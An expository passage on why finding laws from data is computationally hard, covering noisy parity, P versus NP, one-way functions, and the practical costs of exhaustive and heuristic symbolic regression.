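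Now suppose the lamp gives the wrong result in one trial out of ten. The data can still identify the law, because over 500 trials the true candidate agrees with the lamp about 90 per cent of the time, and the chance that any of the 8 × 10^12 wrong candidates reaches 70 per cent is less than one in ten thousand. But elimination no longer works, because the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 2 in 10^46, and adding equations together compounds their errors. A sum of 20 equations is right only 50.6 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

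A searcher also cannot get gradually closer to the answer. A candidate with four of the five right switches matches a working lamp in exactly half of the trials, the same as a candidate with none, because the missing switch is equally likely to be on or off.

| Switches that matter | Length of the law | Clean data, by elimination | Noisy data, testing every candidate at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
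| 5 | 43 bits | about a second | 2.3 hours |
| 10 | 78 bits | about a second | 8 million years |
| 20 | 138 bits | about a second | 10^25 years |

Better methods for noisy data exist, but doubling the number of hidden switches still squares the time they take. Testing every set of k switches out of n takes roughly n^k steps. Gregory Valiant (2012), in *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time*, reduced this to about n^(0.8k) using fast matrix multiplication. The exact exponent is kω/3, where n^ω is roughly the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI has proved ω to be exactly 9/4, which lowers Valiant's exponent to 0.75k.

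The length of a law therefore does not determine how much computation is needed to find it. Finding a 995-bit parity takes a second with clean data, but no known method can feasibly find a 138-bit one with noisy data.

### What gradient descent does with hidden parity

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights in the direction that most reduces the average error. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on hidden parity. The networks found the hidden bits without being given the information that only a few bits mattered. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The error stayed at the level of guessing for most of the training, then suddenly fell.

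Barak and colleagues showed that the network makes steady progress that does not show up in the error, so training only looks like a random search that eventually succeeds by chance. From the start, the weights attached to the relevant bits receive a slightly different push than the other weights do. This difference shrinks as k grows, but it accumulates step by step until the relevant bits dominate.

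This steady progress is still about as slow as enumeration. Any method that learns only from averages over the data faces a lower bound of roughly n^k, because different parities are uncorrelated, and an average that tests for one carries almost no information about the others. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a variant of gradient descent comes close to this bound, with about n^(k−1) examples. Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, found that a wider network can learn from less data, because it in effect searches in parallel, with each extra neuron adding another chance of starting near the right bits.

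The bound doesn't apply to elimination because elimination uses each equation exactly instead of averaging. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that a specially designed network trained by gradient descent can do the same, so the limit applies to ordinary training rather than to neural networks in general. Clean data make the problem easy, but ordinary training doesn't benefit from them.

### Gödel's letter

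A general method may still be able to find whatever structure a problem has. The logician Kurt Gödel raised this possibility in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann in March 1956. Gödel considered machines that decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols in a fixed system of formal logic. He asked how fast φ(n), the number of steps the best possible machine needs in the worst case, must grow with n.

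Finding a proof by trying every string of symbols takes exponential time. A proof of 10,000 symbols from a 32-symbol alphabet is one of 2^50,000 possible strings. If φ(n), the number of steps the best machine needs to decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols, grew only as n², the machine would need about 10^8 steps. Gödel noted that a machine could then take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, because if it found no proof for a large enough n, there would be no reason to think further about the problem. He thought such slow growth quite possible.

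The question is now known as P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. If P equals NP, then whenever a computer can check solutions quickly, it can also find them reasonably quickly. Fortnow gives a version of this for descriptions, in which any fast program that recognises a string can be converted into a fast program that prints it and is longer by at most a constant, if P equals NP.

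Even so, a proof that P = NP might change little in practice. Levin's universal search would already solve all these problems in polynomial time, but with an astronomical constant factor. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha as saying that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

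P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had settled two neighbouring questions that autumn. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, that takes fewer steps than the hypothesis allows.

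The improvement is slight at any realistic size. Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm as a constant times n log log n / √(log n). If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still 0.97n. The algorithm also doesn't give a faster way to solve many other problems in NP, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

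The second result, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, which is calculated by multiplying together one entry from each row and column, then adding up the products for every possible choice of entries. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that no method restricted to addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of operations. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also by Fortnow, points out that ordinary computers may be much more powerful than such restricted methods, so the result does not prove P ≠ NP.

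Fortnow considers the question of whether P equals NP far out of reach for both people and machines. Aaronson, writing a day later, felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Neither offers an argument that would settle the timing, but both expect, like most computer scientists, that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are much harder to solve than to check.

### Finding the shortest fast program

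Gödel's question was about proofs. Soviet researchers in the 1960s asked a similar one about programs, which is closer to the search for laws. They suspected that some problems allow nothing better than *perebor*, the Russian word for brute-force search. One of these problems uses time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define as

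K^t(x) = min { |p| : p outputs x within t(|x|) steps }

where t is a fixed limit, such as the cube of the length of x. Levin's Kt, by contrast, has no fixed limit. A program that achieves K^t(x) is what a scientist would want from a law: the shortest rule that reproduces the data in a reasonable time.

According to the perebor conjecture, finding such a program for a string of n bits takes close to 2^n steps in the worst case. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would rule out only polynomial time. Mazor and Pass (2024), in *Search-to-Decision Reductions for Kolmogorov Complexity*, report that nobody had found a single algorithm for all lengths that was clearly faster than brute force. The conjecture is false if one may build a separate circuit for each length, with any amount of preparation, because circuits of size about 2^(4n/5) are enough. For 100 bits, that would be 2^80 instead of 2^100,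 which is about a million times smaller but still enormous.

Mazor and Pass also asked whether knowing the length of the shortest fast program for a string x helps to find that program. Similar knowledge is enough to solve many puzzles. For example, someone who can tell whether a half-filled Sudoku still has a solution can complete it one square at a time. Their method builds the program one bit at a time. It adds a guessed bit to the end of x and checks whether the longer string still has about the same complexity. If the guess is the first bit of the right program, it does, because a program that prints x can be adapted to print its own code as well. The method then guesses the next bit, and so on.

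Wrong guesses can pass this test too, and the searcher has to keep track of all of them. Their number can grow as 2 to the power of K^t(x) − K(x), the difference in length between the shortest fast program and the shortest program of any speed. For most strings the difference is small and the method is quick. For the others, Mazor and Pass restart from a randomly chosen guess that passed, which reduces the difference. Finding a program of s bits then takes about 2^(εs) steps, where ε can be any fixed number above zero. This is far better than 2^s, but it assumes a fast way to compute the length of the shortest fast program, which nobody has.

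### One-way functions

A problem can be hard in the worst case even if hard cases are rare, so the average-case result in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass, 2020) is more informative. A one-way function is quick to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output for a random input, no fast algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes. In Lu and Oliveira's summary of the theorem, one-way functions exist if and only if it is hard, on average, to estimate K^t(x) for a random string x, where t is a polynomial.

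Both directions of the proof are fairly simple at their core. One uses a function that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with the result. Anyone who can reverse this function can look for a 1-bit program that prints x, then a 2-bit program, and so on, and the length of the first one found is K^t(x). So if K^t is hard to estimate on average, the function must be hard to reverse on a fair share of its outputs, and standard techniques can turn it into a fully one-way function.

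In the other direction, a one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The seed and the generator's code give the longer string a short description, while a truly random string almost never has one. A fast method for estimating K^t would therefore distinguish the two. The main technical difficulty for Liu and Pass was making these pseudorandom strings common enough that any estimator accurate on most strings must also handle them.

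If one-way functions exist, some short, fast rules generate data that no fast method can distinguish from noise. Checking a candidate rule against such data is fast, and the data are enough to determine the correct rule, but searching for it is still infeasible in typical cases.

The existence of one-way functions is also unsettled. A proof that they exist would also prove P ≠ NP, so it can't come before that problem is solved. A disproof would mean that all ordinary encryption is breakable in principle. AI systems have weakened some candidates. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that unreleased models found flaws in some of the mathematical problems used for encryption. Anthropic's algorithm attacks structured lattices. These problems are closely related to the faulty lamp, but they use larger numbers and equations that follow a regular pattern.

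In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) calls the attack theoretical because it would need a quantum computer far more powerful than today's. He recommends hash functions as a less patterned alternative, and he runs a company whose technology is based on them. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were holding at least one major cryptographic result, but much less sure what it was. The lattice attack may be the result he had heard about. None of this settles whether one-way functions exist, because breaking one candidate does not break the others.

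### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Russell Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five possible worlds, which differ in whether a machine can work out the rule behind its data. No proof so far rules out any of them.

| World | What is true there | Can a fast machine learn a short, fast rule from data? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good | Yes, in every case |
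| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but nobody can readily produce one | Yes, in nearly every case |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to produce, but one-way functions don't exist | Well enough to predict, in typical cases |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Not in general, even in typical cases |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists too | Not in general, even in typical cases |

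In Algorithmica, Occam's razor would be a practical algorithm. A computer given examples of any task could find the simplest program consistent with them and use it on new cases. Impagliazzo considered Pessiland the worst of his five worlds because it has hard problems but no cryptography. Learning is a partial exception, since Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that without one-way functions a machine can extrapolate data from any fast random process almost as well as someone who knows the process. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) extended this to learners that start with no knowledge of how the data arise.

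The boundary for automated induction therefore lies between Pessiland and Minicrypt. Most cryptographers believe we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, mainly because decades of attacks have failed to break many ciphers.

### Fitting formulas

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula, including its form and not only its constants, that fits a set of data. Researchers had long assumed that it was NP-hard, and Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, supplied a proof. It starts from the unbounded subset-sum problem, which asks whether one can reach a target by adding up given whole numbers, using each as often as one likes. This problem is known to be NP-hard, and the proof disguises it as a search for a formula:

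1. Make a data set with a single observation, in which each of the given numbers is the value of one variable.
2. Make the target the measured result.
3. Allow no operation except addition, and require an exact fit.

Suppose a subset-sum problem has the numbers 6, 9 and 20 and the target 44. The corresponding observation is x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y = 44, and the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₂ + x₃ fits it. If the target is 43, no formula fits, because no sum of 6s, 9s and 20s equals 43. A fast method for symbolic regression would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly, and so every problem in NP. The proof also works if formulas may contain a free constant, because adding a second observation in which every variable and the result are zero forces the constant to be zero.

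These hard cases don't resemble laboratory data. Subset-sum problems are hard only when the numbers have very many digits, all known exactly, and no instrument provides such numbers. For shorter numbers, a computer can build a table of all the totals it can reach in about as many steps as the target multiplied by the number of variables. With 100 variables and ten-digit values, that is around 10^12 steps.

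Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, object that the earlier proof covers only sums, while scientists use formulas such as sin(x² + 2x³). They offer a broader proof, but it appears to go in the wrong direction. It restates symbolic regression as a hard problem about finding trees in a network, which doesn't show that symbolic regression is hard, because easy problems can also be restated as hard ones. A proof of hardness has to turn every case of the known hard problem into a case of symbolic regression.

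The objection has some force, because allowing more operations can make the task easier. Allowing multiplication and free constants makes the hypothesis space far larger than allowing only sums, but a computer can then quickly write down a polynomial that passes through every data point, as long as no two points share the same inputs. The task becomes hard again when the formula must also be short.

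### Extracting equations of motion

Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2012), in *Extracting Dynamical Equations from Experimental Data is NP Hard*, proved a result that is closer to physics. Suppose a system has d possible states and changes at random. An experimenter measures the probability of going from each state to each other state over one second, and puts the results in a d × d matrix M. The underlying dynamical equation is another matrix L, which gives the rates of change at each instant. The two are related by

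M = e^L

so finding L means taking the logarithm of a matrix. A matrix can have infinitely many logarithms, for the same reason that a wheel which has turned by 10 degrees looks the same as one which has turned by 370. Each rotating part of the system may have made any whole number of extra turns between measurements. Only some combinations of these whole numbers give a possible equation, in which no rate is negative.

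Cubitt and colleagues showed how to construct matrices for which picking the right combination amounts to solving a logical puzzle similar to 3-SAT. The problem is NP-hard for both classical and quantum systems, and more precise measurements don't remove the difficulty. The problem becomes hard as the number of states grows, but they found that for a fixed number of states, the computing time grows only moderately with the precision required.

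An experimenter can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the experiment so that nothing in the system can make half a turn between two measurements. Only one logarithm is then possible, and a computer can find it quickly. The constructed matrices are also not short laws, because their entries encode an arbitrary puzzle whose length grows with the number of states.

### From hard problems to laws of nature

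An NP-hardness theorem states that, unless P = NP, every fast method fails on some cases. It does not describe typical cases or those that arise in nature. Finding mathematical proofs of a given length is also NP-hard, and nobody has shown that P = NP, yet by November 2026 AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis and many other long-standing conjectures. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he had expected machine learning to deliver most of the benefits of P = NP without breaking cryptography, but had not foreseen that within five years AI models would be finding proofs themselves. He now has trouble naming a practical problem, other than code-breaking, that still needs P = NP.

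The known laws of physics also have features that make a search easier. They are mostly local, meaning that what happens at a point depends on its immediate surroundings. They have symmetries, such as being the same everywhere, and they combine a small number of quantities. In the problem with the switches, locality alone would cut the number of candidates from 8 × 10^12 to about 125,000 if all five switches had to lie within a stretch of ten neighbours. A computer could test them all in a fraction of a second, even with a faulty lamp.

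The laws in textbooks are a biased sample, however, because they are the ones people managed to find. A law as hard to find as a noisy parity function would probably have gone unnoticed, and its effects would have been mistaken for random error.

Cryptography shows that such rules can exist in the physical world. The AES cipher, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, scrambles data in blocks of 128 bits. Its design is public, so only the key is unknown, and in the basic version the key is 128 bits long. Two blocks and their scrambled versions are almost certainly enough to identify the key, and checking a proposed key takes a tiny fraction of a second. But trying every key at 10^18 keys per second would take about 10^13 years, and no published attack is much faster. Basu and Sabin note that AI has not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption.

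An AES chip obeys the same local and symmetric physics as everything else, but its overall behaviour is hard to decode, so simple physics does not guarantee that a system is easy to decode. The cipher is hard to break because it mixes the data in ten rounds and an attacker sees only the input and output. Anyone who could read the data after a single round could easily recover the key. Cipher designers take care to hide these intermediate stages, but scientists can often measure the intermediate stages of the systems they study.

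## What equation search costs in practice

Symbolic regression is NP-hard in the worst case, but scientists run it on real measurements, where they can count the work it takes. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) describes a program that tests every formula up to a given size. The program's runs show how long the known laws are and how many other formulas a search must test to reach them.

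### Testing every formula up to ten nodes

The program treats a formula as a tree. In θ/x, the division sign sits at the top, and the constant θ and the variable x hang from it, which makes three nodes. Every operator, variable and constant counts as one node. In the main example the language has eight symbols: the variable x, an adjustable constant θ, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, and "one over". The search has five steps:

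1. Build the tree shapes. The program writes out lists of the digits 0, 1 and 2, where each digit is the number of arguments a node takes, and keeps the lists that form a complete tree. There are 81 such lists for four nodes, and only four of them are trees.
2. Fill in the operators. Each shape receives every combination of symbols that fits it.
3. Remove duplicates. θ + x and x + θ are the same function. So are θx and x/θ, because the constant can take any value.
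4. Fit the constants. An optimiser adjusts them to the data from up to 30 random starting points, since a single attempt may get stuck.
5. Rank the formulas by total description length.

The ranking uses the two-part code. The length of a formula is still k log n, with a separate term for the constants. The logarithm is now natural, so lengths are in nats (about 1.44 bits each). Each digit of a constant adds length, so the program keeps a digit only if it shortens the corrections by more than that.

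| Up to 10 nodes | Number | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of symbols | about 168 million | 27.3 |
| Valid trees | 5.2 million | 22.3 |
| Unique functions | 134,234 | 17.0 |
| Functions with constants to fit | 119,861 | 16.9 |

The figure for strings looks low, since eight symbols in ten places already give 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, strings. Even with the lower figure, discarding nonsense and duplicates shortens the list by a factor of 1,250, or about ten bits, before the program uses any data.

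Many formulas that physicists use are short enough to be on this list.

| Nodes | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | θ₀/x | gravitational potential of a point mass |
| 5 | θ₀x^θ₁ | any power law |
| 7 | θ₀ + θ₁x^θ₂ | Friedmann-type equation for the expansion of the universe |
| 9 | θ₀/(x(x + θ₁)^θ₂) | density of dark matter around a galaxy |

Newton's law of gravitation also has nine symbols, but it relates several variables, and this version of the program handles only one.

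### What an extra node costs

Desmond says that a full run at ten nodes takes about 200 CPU-hours, and that even far more computing would extend the limit by only about one node. One reason is that the program has to compare formulas with each other to find duplicates, which is hard to split across many processors. Bartlett and colleagues estimate that with eight symbols, the time for generating the formulas grows about twelvefold with each node. If the whole run grew at that rate, 20 nodes would take around 10^13 CPU-hours, or more than a thousand years on a million processors.

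Better algorithms have achieved more than bigger computers. Kronberger, Olivetti de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, used a faster way of recognising duplicates to list all 1,083,803 unique functions of up to 12 nodes in five to ten hours on one core of a desktop computer. Fitting the constants then became the bottleneck, taking about five days on 320 cores for a single set of galaxy data. In the terms of Levin's bound, the main constraint was now t, the time each candidate needs, rather than the number of candidates. Desmond expects a planned rewrite of the original program to reach about 13 nodes. Ford, Desmond and colleagues (2026), in *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions*, still give ten nodes as the feasible limit.

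### Exhaustive search against heuristic search

Most symbolic regression programs test only some of the possible formulas. The most common method is genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas, discards those that fit badly, and makes new ones by altering the survivors or swapping parts between them. It can reach much longer formulas than an exhaustive search can, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

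Desmond reports a test on one of the simplest standard benchmarks, 100,000 noiseless points from an undisclosed formula in one variable. Exhaustive search found a nearly perfect fit at seven nodes:

y = θ₁ · θ₀^(x²), with θ₀ = 0.6065 and θ₁ = 0.3989

These constants are 1/√e and 1/√(2π), so the formula is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve. Of the five other programs, only Operon found it, in an unnecessarily long form with 11 nodes. PySR, DataModeler, FFX and QLattice returned approximations. Bartlett and colleagues ran PySR and DataModeler for ten hours each on 24 cores, but the results were the same after five hours.

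This was a single problem, and the developers of the exhaustive program chose it. Kronberger and colleagues made a broader comparison, checking the results of genetic programming against the complete list of short functions. They ran genetic programming 50 times each on measurements of friction in rough pipes and data about the rotation of galaxies. With the same limits on length, no run found the best formula for either dataset. To reach a given quality of fit, genetic programming visited roughly ten times as many formulas as a random search that drew from the list without repeats. Only 10 to 20 per cent of the formulas it visited were new, and in the shortest searches on the pipe data about half simplified to a constant.

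Genetic programming needed far fewer evaluations of the data overall than the exhaustive program, because it runs only one short fit on each formula, while the exhaustive program may restart a fit hundreds of times. The random search also had an advantage over genetic programming, since duplicates had already been removed from its list of formulas. And when Kronberger and colleagues allowed 20 nodes, genetic programming found a formula for the pipes that fits better than any with 12. Up to about a dozen nodes, though, genetic programming does not beat random search at choosing which formulas to try.

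### When the search succeeds and the data fall short

Because exhaustive search misses nothing within its limits, it can separate two kinds of failure that usually look alike. Bartlett and colleagues applied it to the expansion of the universe. In the standard model of cosmology, the square of the expansion rate follows the Friedmann equation

H² = θ₀ + θ₁x³

where x is the factor by which the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way to us. One data set had 32 estimates of the expansion rate from ageing galaxies, and the other had 1,590 supernovae. The program found the Friedmann equation in both cases, but ranked 38 other functions above it for the galaxies and 36 for the supernovae. The winner for the galaxies was H² = θ₀x².

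| Description length for the galaxies, in nats | θ₀x² | Friedmann equation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to the data | 8.36 | 7.28 |
| Formula | 5.49 | 12.48 |
| Constants | 2.53 | 3.76 |
| Total | 16.39 | 23.51 |

The Friedmann equation fits slightly better, but its extra symbols add about seven nats to the description length, while the better fit reduces it by only one. From the difference in total description length, Desmond calculates odds of about 1,240 to 1 against the equation. This calculation is based on the assumption that shorter formulas are more probable and leaves out everything else cosmologists know, so neither Desmond nor Bartlett and colleagues treat the odds as evidence against the standard model.

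The data cannot yet identify the law, so a faster or more thorough search would not have helped. To find out what data would be enough, Bartlett and colleagues generated artificial measurements from the Friedmann equation. At the present uncertainty of about 20 per cent, the true equation ranked first only with about 1,000 measurements. At half that uncertainty a few hundred were enough, and at 5 per cent ten were enough.

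The same thing happens in other parts of astronomy. Ford and colleagues found many functions that describe the numbers of galaxies of different brightness more economically than the Schechter function, the standard formula since 1976. They had to check separately which ones behave sensibly beyond the range of the data. The most extreme case in Desmond's review concerns inflation, a burst of expansion in the first instant of the universe. Only three measured numbers constrain the function describing the energy that drove it. The exhaustive program ranked exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which has just six nodes, first and Starobinsky's model, a leading physical model, 1,272nd. Desmond thinks the top-ranked function is unlikely to come from any sensible theory.

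### A limit set by noise

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, worked out how much noise it takes to make a true formula unrecoverable. They compare it with the simplest possible rival, a constant. Choosing the constant saves Δ nats, the difference in length between the two formulas. It also saves ½(c − 1) ln N nats because the true formula has c constants to write down, each with a precision that depends on the number of measurements, N. In return, the corrections get longer. If v is the variance of the true formula's values over the measured range and s is the standard deviation of the noise, the corrections grow by about Nv/2s² nats when the noise is large. The savings equal the cost when

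s = √( Nv / (2Δ + (c − 1) ln N) )

Above this level of noise, a single constant describes the data more briefly than the true formula does, and no method can recover the formula from the data alone. With 1,000 measurements and a formula with three constants, the noise limit is about 4.3 times the spread of the formula's values if the formula is 20 nats longer than a single constant, and 2.4 times if it is 80 nats longer.

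The equation gives an upper limit on noise, since another rival may beat the true formula at a lower noise level. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested it by generating 40 data sets from known formulas at each noise level. The formulas became unrecoverable abruptly, close to the predicted level. The equation also implies that halving the noise helps about as much as taking four times as many measurements, which agrees with the artificial data on the expansion of the universe.

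At a fixed noise level, the number of measurements needed is roughly proportional to the length of the law, as in the Occam bound. It also depends on the prior, because Δ is the logarithm of the ratio of the constant's prior probability to the true formula's. A scientist with good reason to expect a certain kind of law can therefore recover it from noisier data, and with less searching, than a program that counts symbols.

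### Cutting a problem into smaller ones

The formulas in physics textbooks often have several variables and far more than ten nodes. The longest formula in a standard benchmark, taken mostly from Richard Feynman's lectures on physics, has 40 nodes. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) calculate that even if the exact shape of its tree were known, there would be about 1.4 × 10^32 ways to label the nodes. Trying them all, a search of 107 bits, would take more than four million years at 10^18 labellings a second. Their program solves the typical problem in this benchmark in six minutes on a single processor core.

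The method goes back to Udrescu and Tegmark's *AI Feynman* (2019). They observed that formulas in physics tend to have properties that a program can test for before it knows the formula. The quantities have units, the functions are smooth, and parts of the formulas are often simple polynomials. Many formulas also have symmetries, or separate into parts with no variables in common.

Their program's treatment of gravitation shows what this achieves. The table of data has nine input variables, G, two masses and six coordinates, and the formula behind it is

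F = Gm₁m₂ / ((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²)

Both sides of an equation must have the same units, so the program can replace the nine variables with six pure ratios, such as m₂/m₁. It then trains a neural network to predict the force, which lets it estimate the force at points where there are no data. Adding the same amount to both y coordinates doesn't change the force, so only the difference between them matters, and the same holds for z. That leaves four variables. The program then finds that the mass ratio multiplies a function of the other three, which splits the problem in two. The mass part is trivial, and the reciprocal of the other part is a polynomial, which the program fits by solving linear equations, so it never has to guess a string of symbols.

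Splitting a formula is so effective because the numbers of candidates for its parts multiply when the parts are searched together. If a 40-bit formula is the product of two 20-bit parts, a blind search for the whole needs about a trillion tests, while separate searches for the parts need about two million in total.

The program passes whatever remains after the splitting to a brute-force search, which tries strings in order of length. For this search, Udrescu and Tegmark measure a formula's length as log₂ of its position in the list of strings tried, so description length equals the logarithm of the blind search cost by definition. The other parts of the program are there to avoid running this search in full.

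AI Feynman solved all 100 equations in its main test, against 71 for Eureqa, the best earlier program. On a harder set it raised the success rate from 15 to 90 per cent. However, it handled noise poorly and tested for a rather short list of patterns. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) made the method much more robust to noise and added more general symmetries. *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* (2026) extends the tests to formulas whose parts share a variable or carry an added constant, and finds more ways to split the benchmark formulas than AI Feynman does.

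Ibata and colleagues concentrated on the accuracy of the tests. If a function is a sum g(u) + h(v), the effect of changing u does not depend on v, so the mixed second derivative is zero. Ordinary neural networks estimate second derivatives too poorly for this test, which becomes unreliable with an error of 10 per cent, so they built a network whose derivatives can be calculated exactly. Checking units removes many of the remaining candidates, since fewer than 5 per cent of small expression trees may be dimensionally valid in a typical problem. Their program recovered all 120 noiseless equations in the benchmark from 4,000 data points each, 90 per cent of them within 1.1 hours.

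These successes partly reflect the benchmark. Its formulas come from textbooks, so they were already known and have been public for years. The program of Ibata and colleagues also includes templates for well-known curves that physicists had already discovered, such as the one in Planck's law of radiation. For this reason, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, built a benchmark with secret formulas. They also report that all the algorithms known at the time recovered a smaller share of formulas as length increased. Splitting formulas postpones the exponential growth in computation, but a formula that cannot be split takes as much computation as before.

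### Kepler's third law and the choice of variables

BACON, the best-known early program for finding laws, needed almost no search. Pat Langley wrote it in the late 1970s and later worked on it with Herbert Simon and others. It looks for combinations of measured quantities that stay constant, using three main rules. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. If a quantity is constant, it reports a law.

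Johannes Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the length of its year, P. With distances in units of the Earth's and times in Earth years, BACON's steps look like this:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
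| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

BACON rediscovers Kepler's third law from each planet's distance from the sun, D, and its orbital period, P. D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the ratio by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two terms and gets D³/P², which is constant. BACON tries only three combinations to find this expression, which has nine symbols in operator-first notation, while D, P and the four operations of arithmetic can form about 10 million strings of that length.

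In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary data as two columns of numbers, without saying what they were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using rules of thumb much like BACON's. Kepler had been looking for a relation between the distances and periods since the 1590s and found it only in 1618.

Both the program and the volunteers were given the right two columns of data, a planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P). David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter raised this objection to BACON in 1992, arguing that deciding which quantities matter is much of the work of discovery. Astronomers on Earth can't measure a planet's distance from the sun directly. They see angles and dates, and need Copernicus's model of the solar system to turn them into D and P.

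A rough calculation shows how much the choice of variables can be worth. For Mercury and Venus, if the orbits are treated as circles, D is the sine of a, the largest angle the planet reaches from the sun. The year follows from S, the time the planet takes to return to the same position relative to the Earth and the sun, since 1/P = 1 + 1/S. In terms of what the astronomer sees, Kepler's law becomes

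sin³(a) · (1 + 1/S)² = 1

The left side takes 20 symbols to write with sine, the number 1 and the four operations of arithmetic. There are about 10^18 strings of that length, compared with 10 million of the length needed for D³/P². Choosing D and P in advance therefore saved about 37 bits of search, more than the 23 bits that remained. The exact numbers depend on the alphabet, and the outer planets need a different formula, but finding the variables was most of the search for this law.

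Some programs construct their own variables. A later version of BACON could introduce hidden properties of objects, such as mass, to explain regularities in its data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe AI-Newton, a recent system that defines concepts such as mass and energy by looking for quantities that stay constant across experiments. Ibata and colleagues gave their program the separate gravitational contributions of gas and stars in a sample of galaxies, and it found how to combine them into the one quantity that best predicts how the galaxies rotate. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a test environment, Science-Gym, in which a program must also design the experiments and collect the data.

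In each case, though, people still chose the raw measurements or the setting. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), which applies the method to the moon's motion, reports that reliance on experts to prepare the data, and above all to choose the coordinates, still limits automated symbolic regression.

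## How prior knowledge shortens the search

Kepler's law takes 20 symbols to write for someone who sees only angles and dates, but nine for someone who already has the planets' distances and periods. A law's conditional description length is the number of bits needed to write it down for a reader who already has certain knowledge. If h is the law and D is everything the searcher already knows, the ideal measure is K(h|D), the length of the shortest program that outputs h when it can read D. Search cost depends on K(h|D), which can be far smaller than K(h), the length of the shortest program that outputs h without D.

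Coulomb's law of electric force is Newton's law of gravitation with charges in place of masses and a different constant. A physicist who knows Newton's law needs only a few bits to specify the substitution.

### From probability to number of tries

An ordered search reaches a candidate of probability P within 1/P tests, but a language model proposes candidates at random and may propose the same one twice. If each proposal is right with probability P, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

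1 − (1 − P)^k

and the average wait for the first success is 1/P tries. So random proposals need about as many tests as an ordered list, though an unlucky searcher may wait several times longer.

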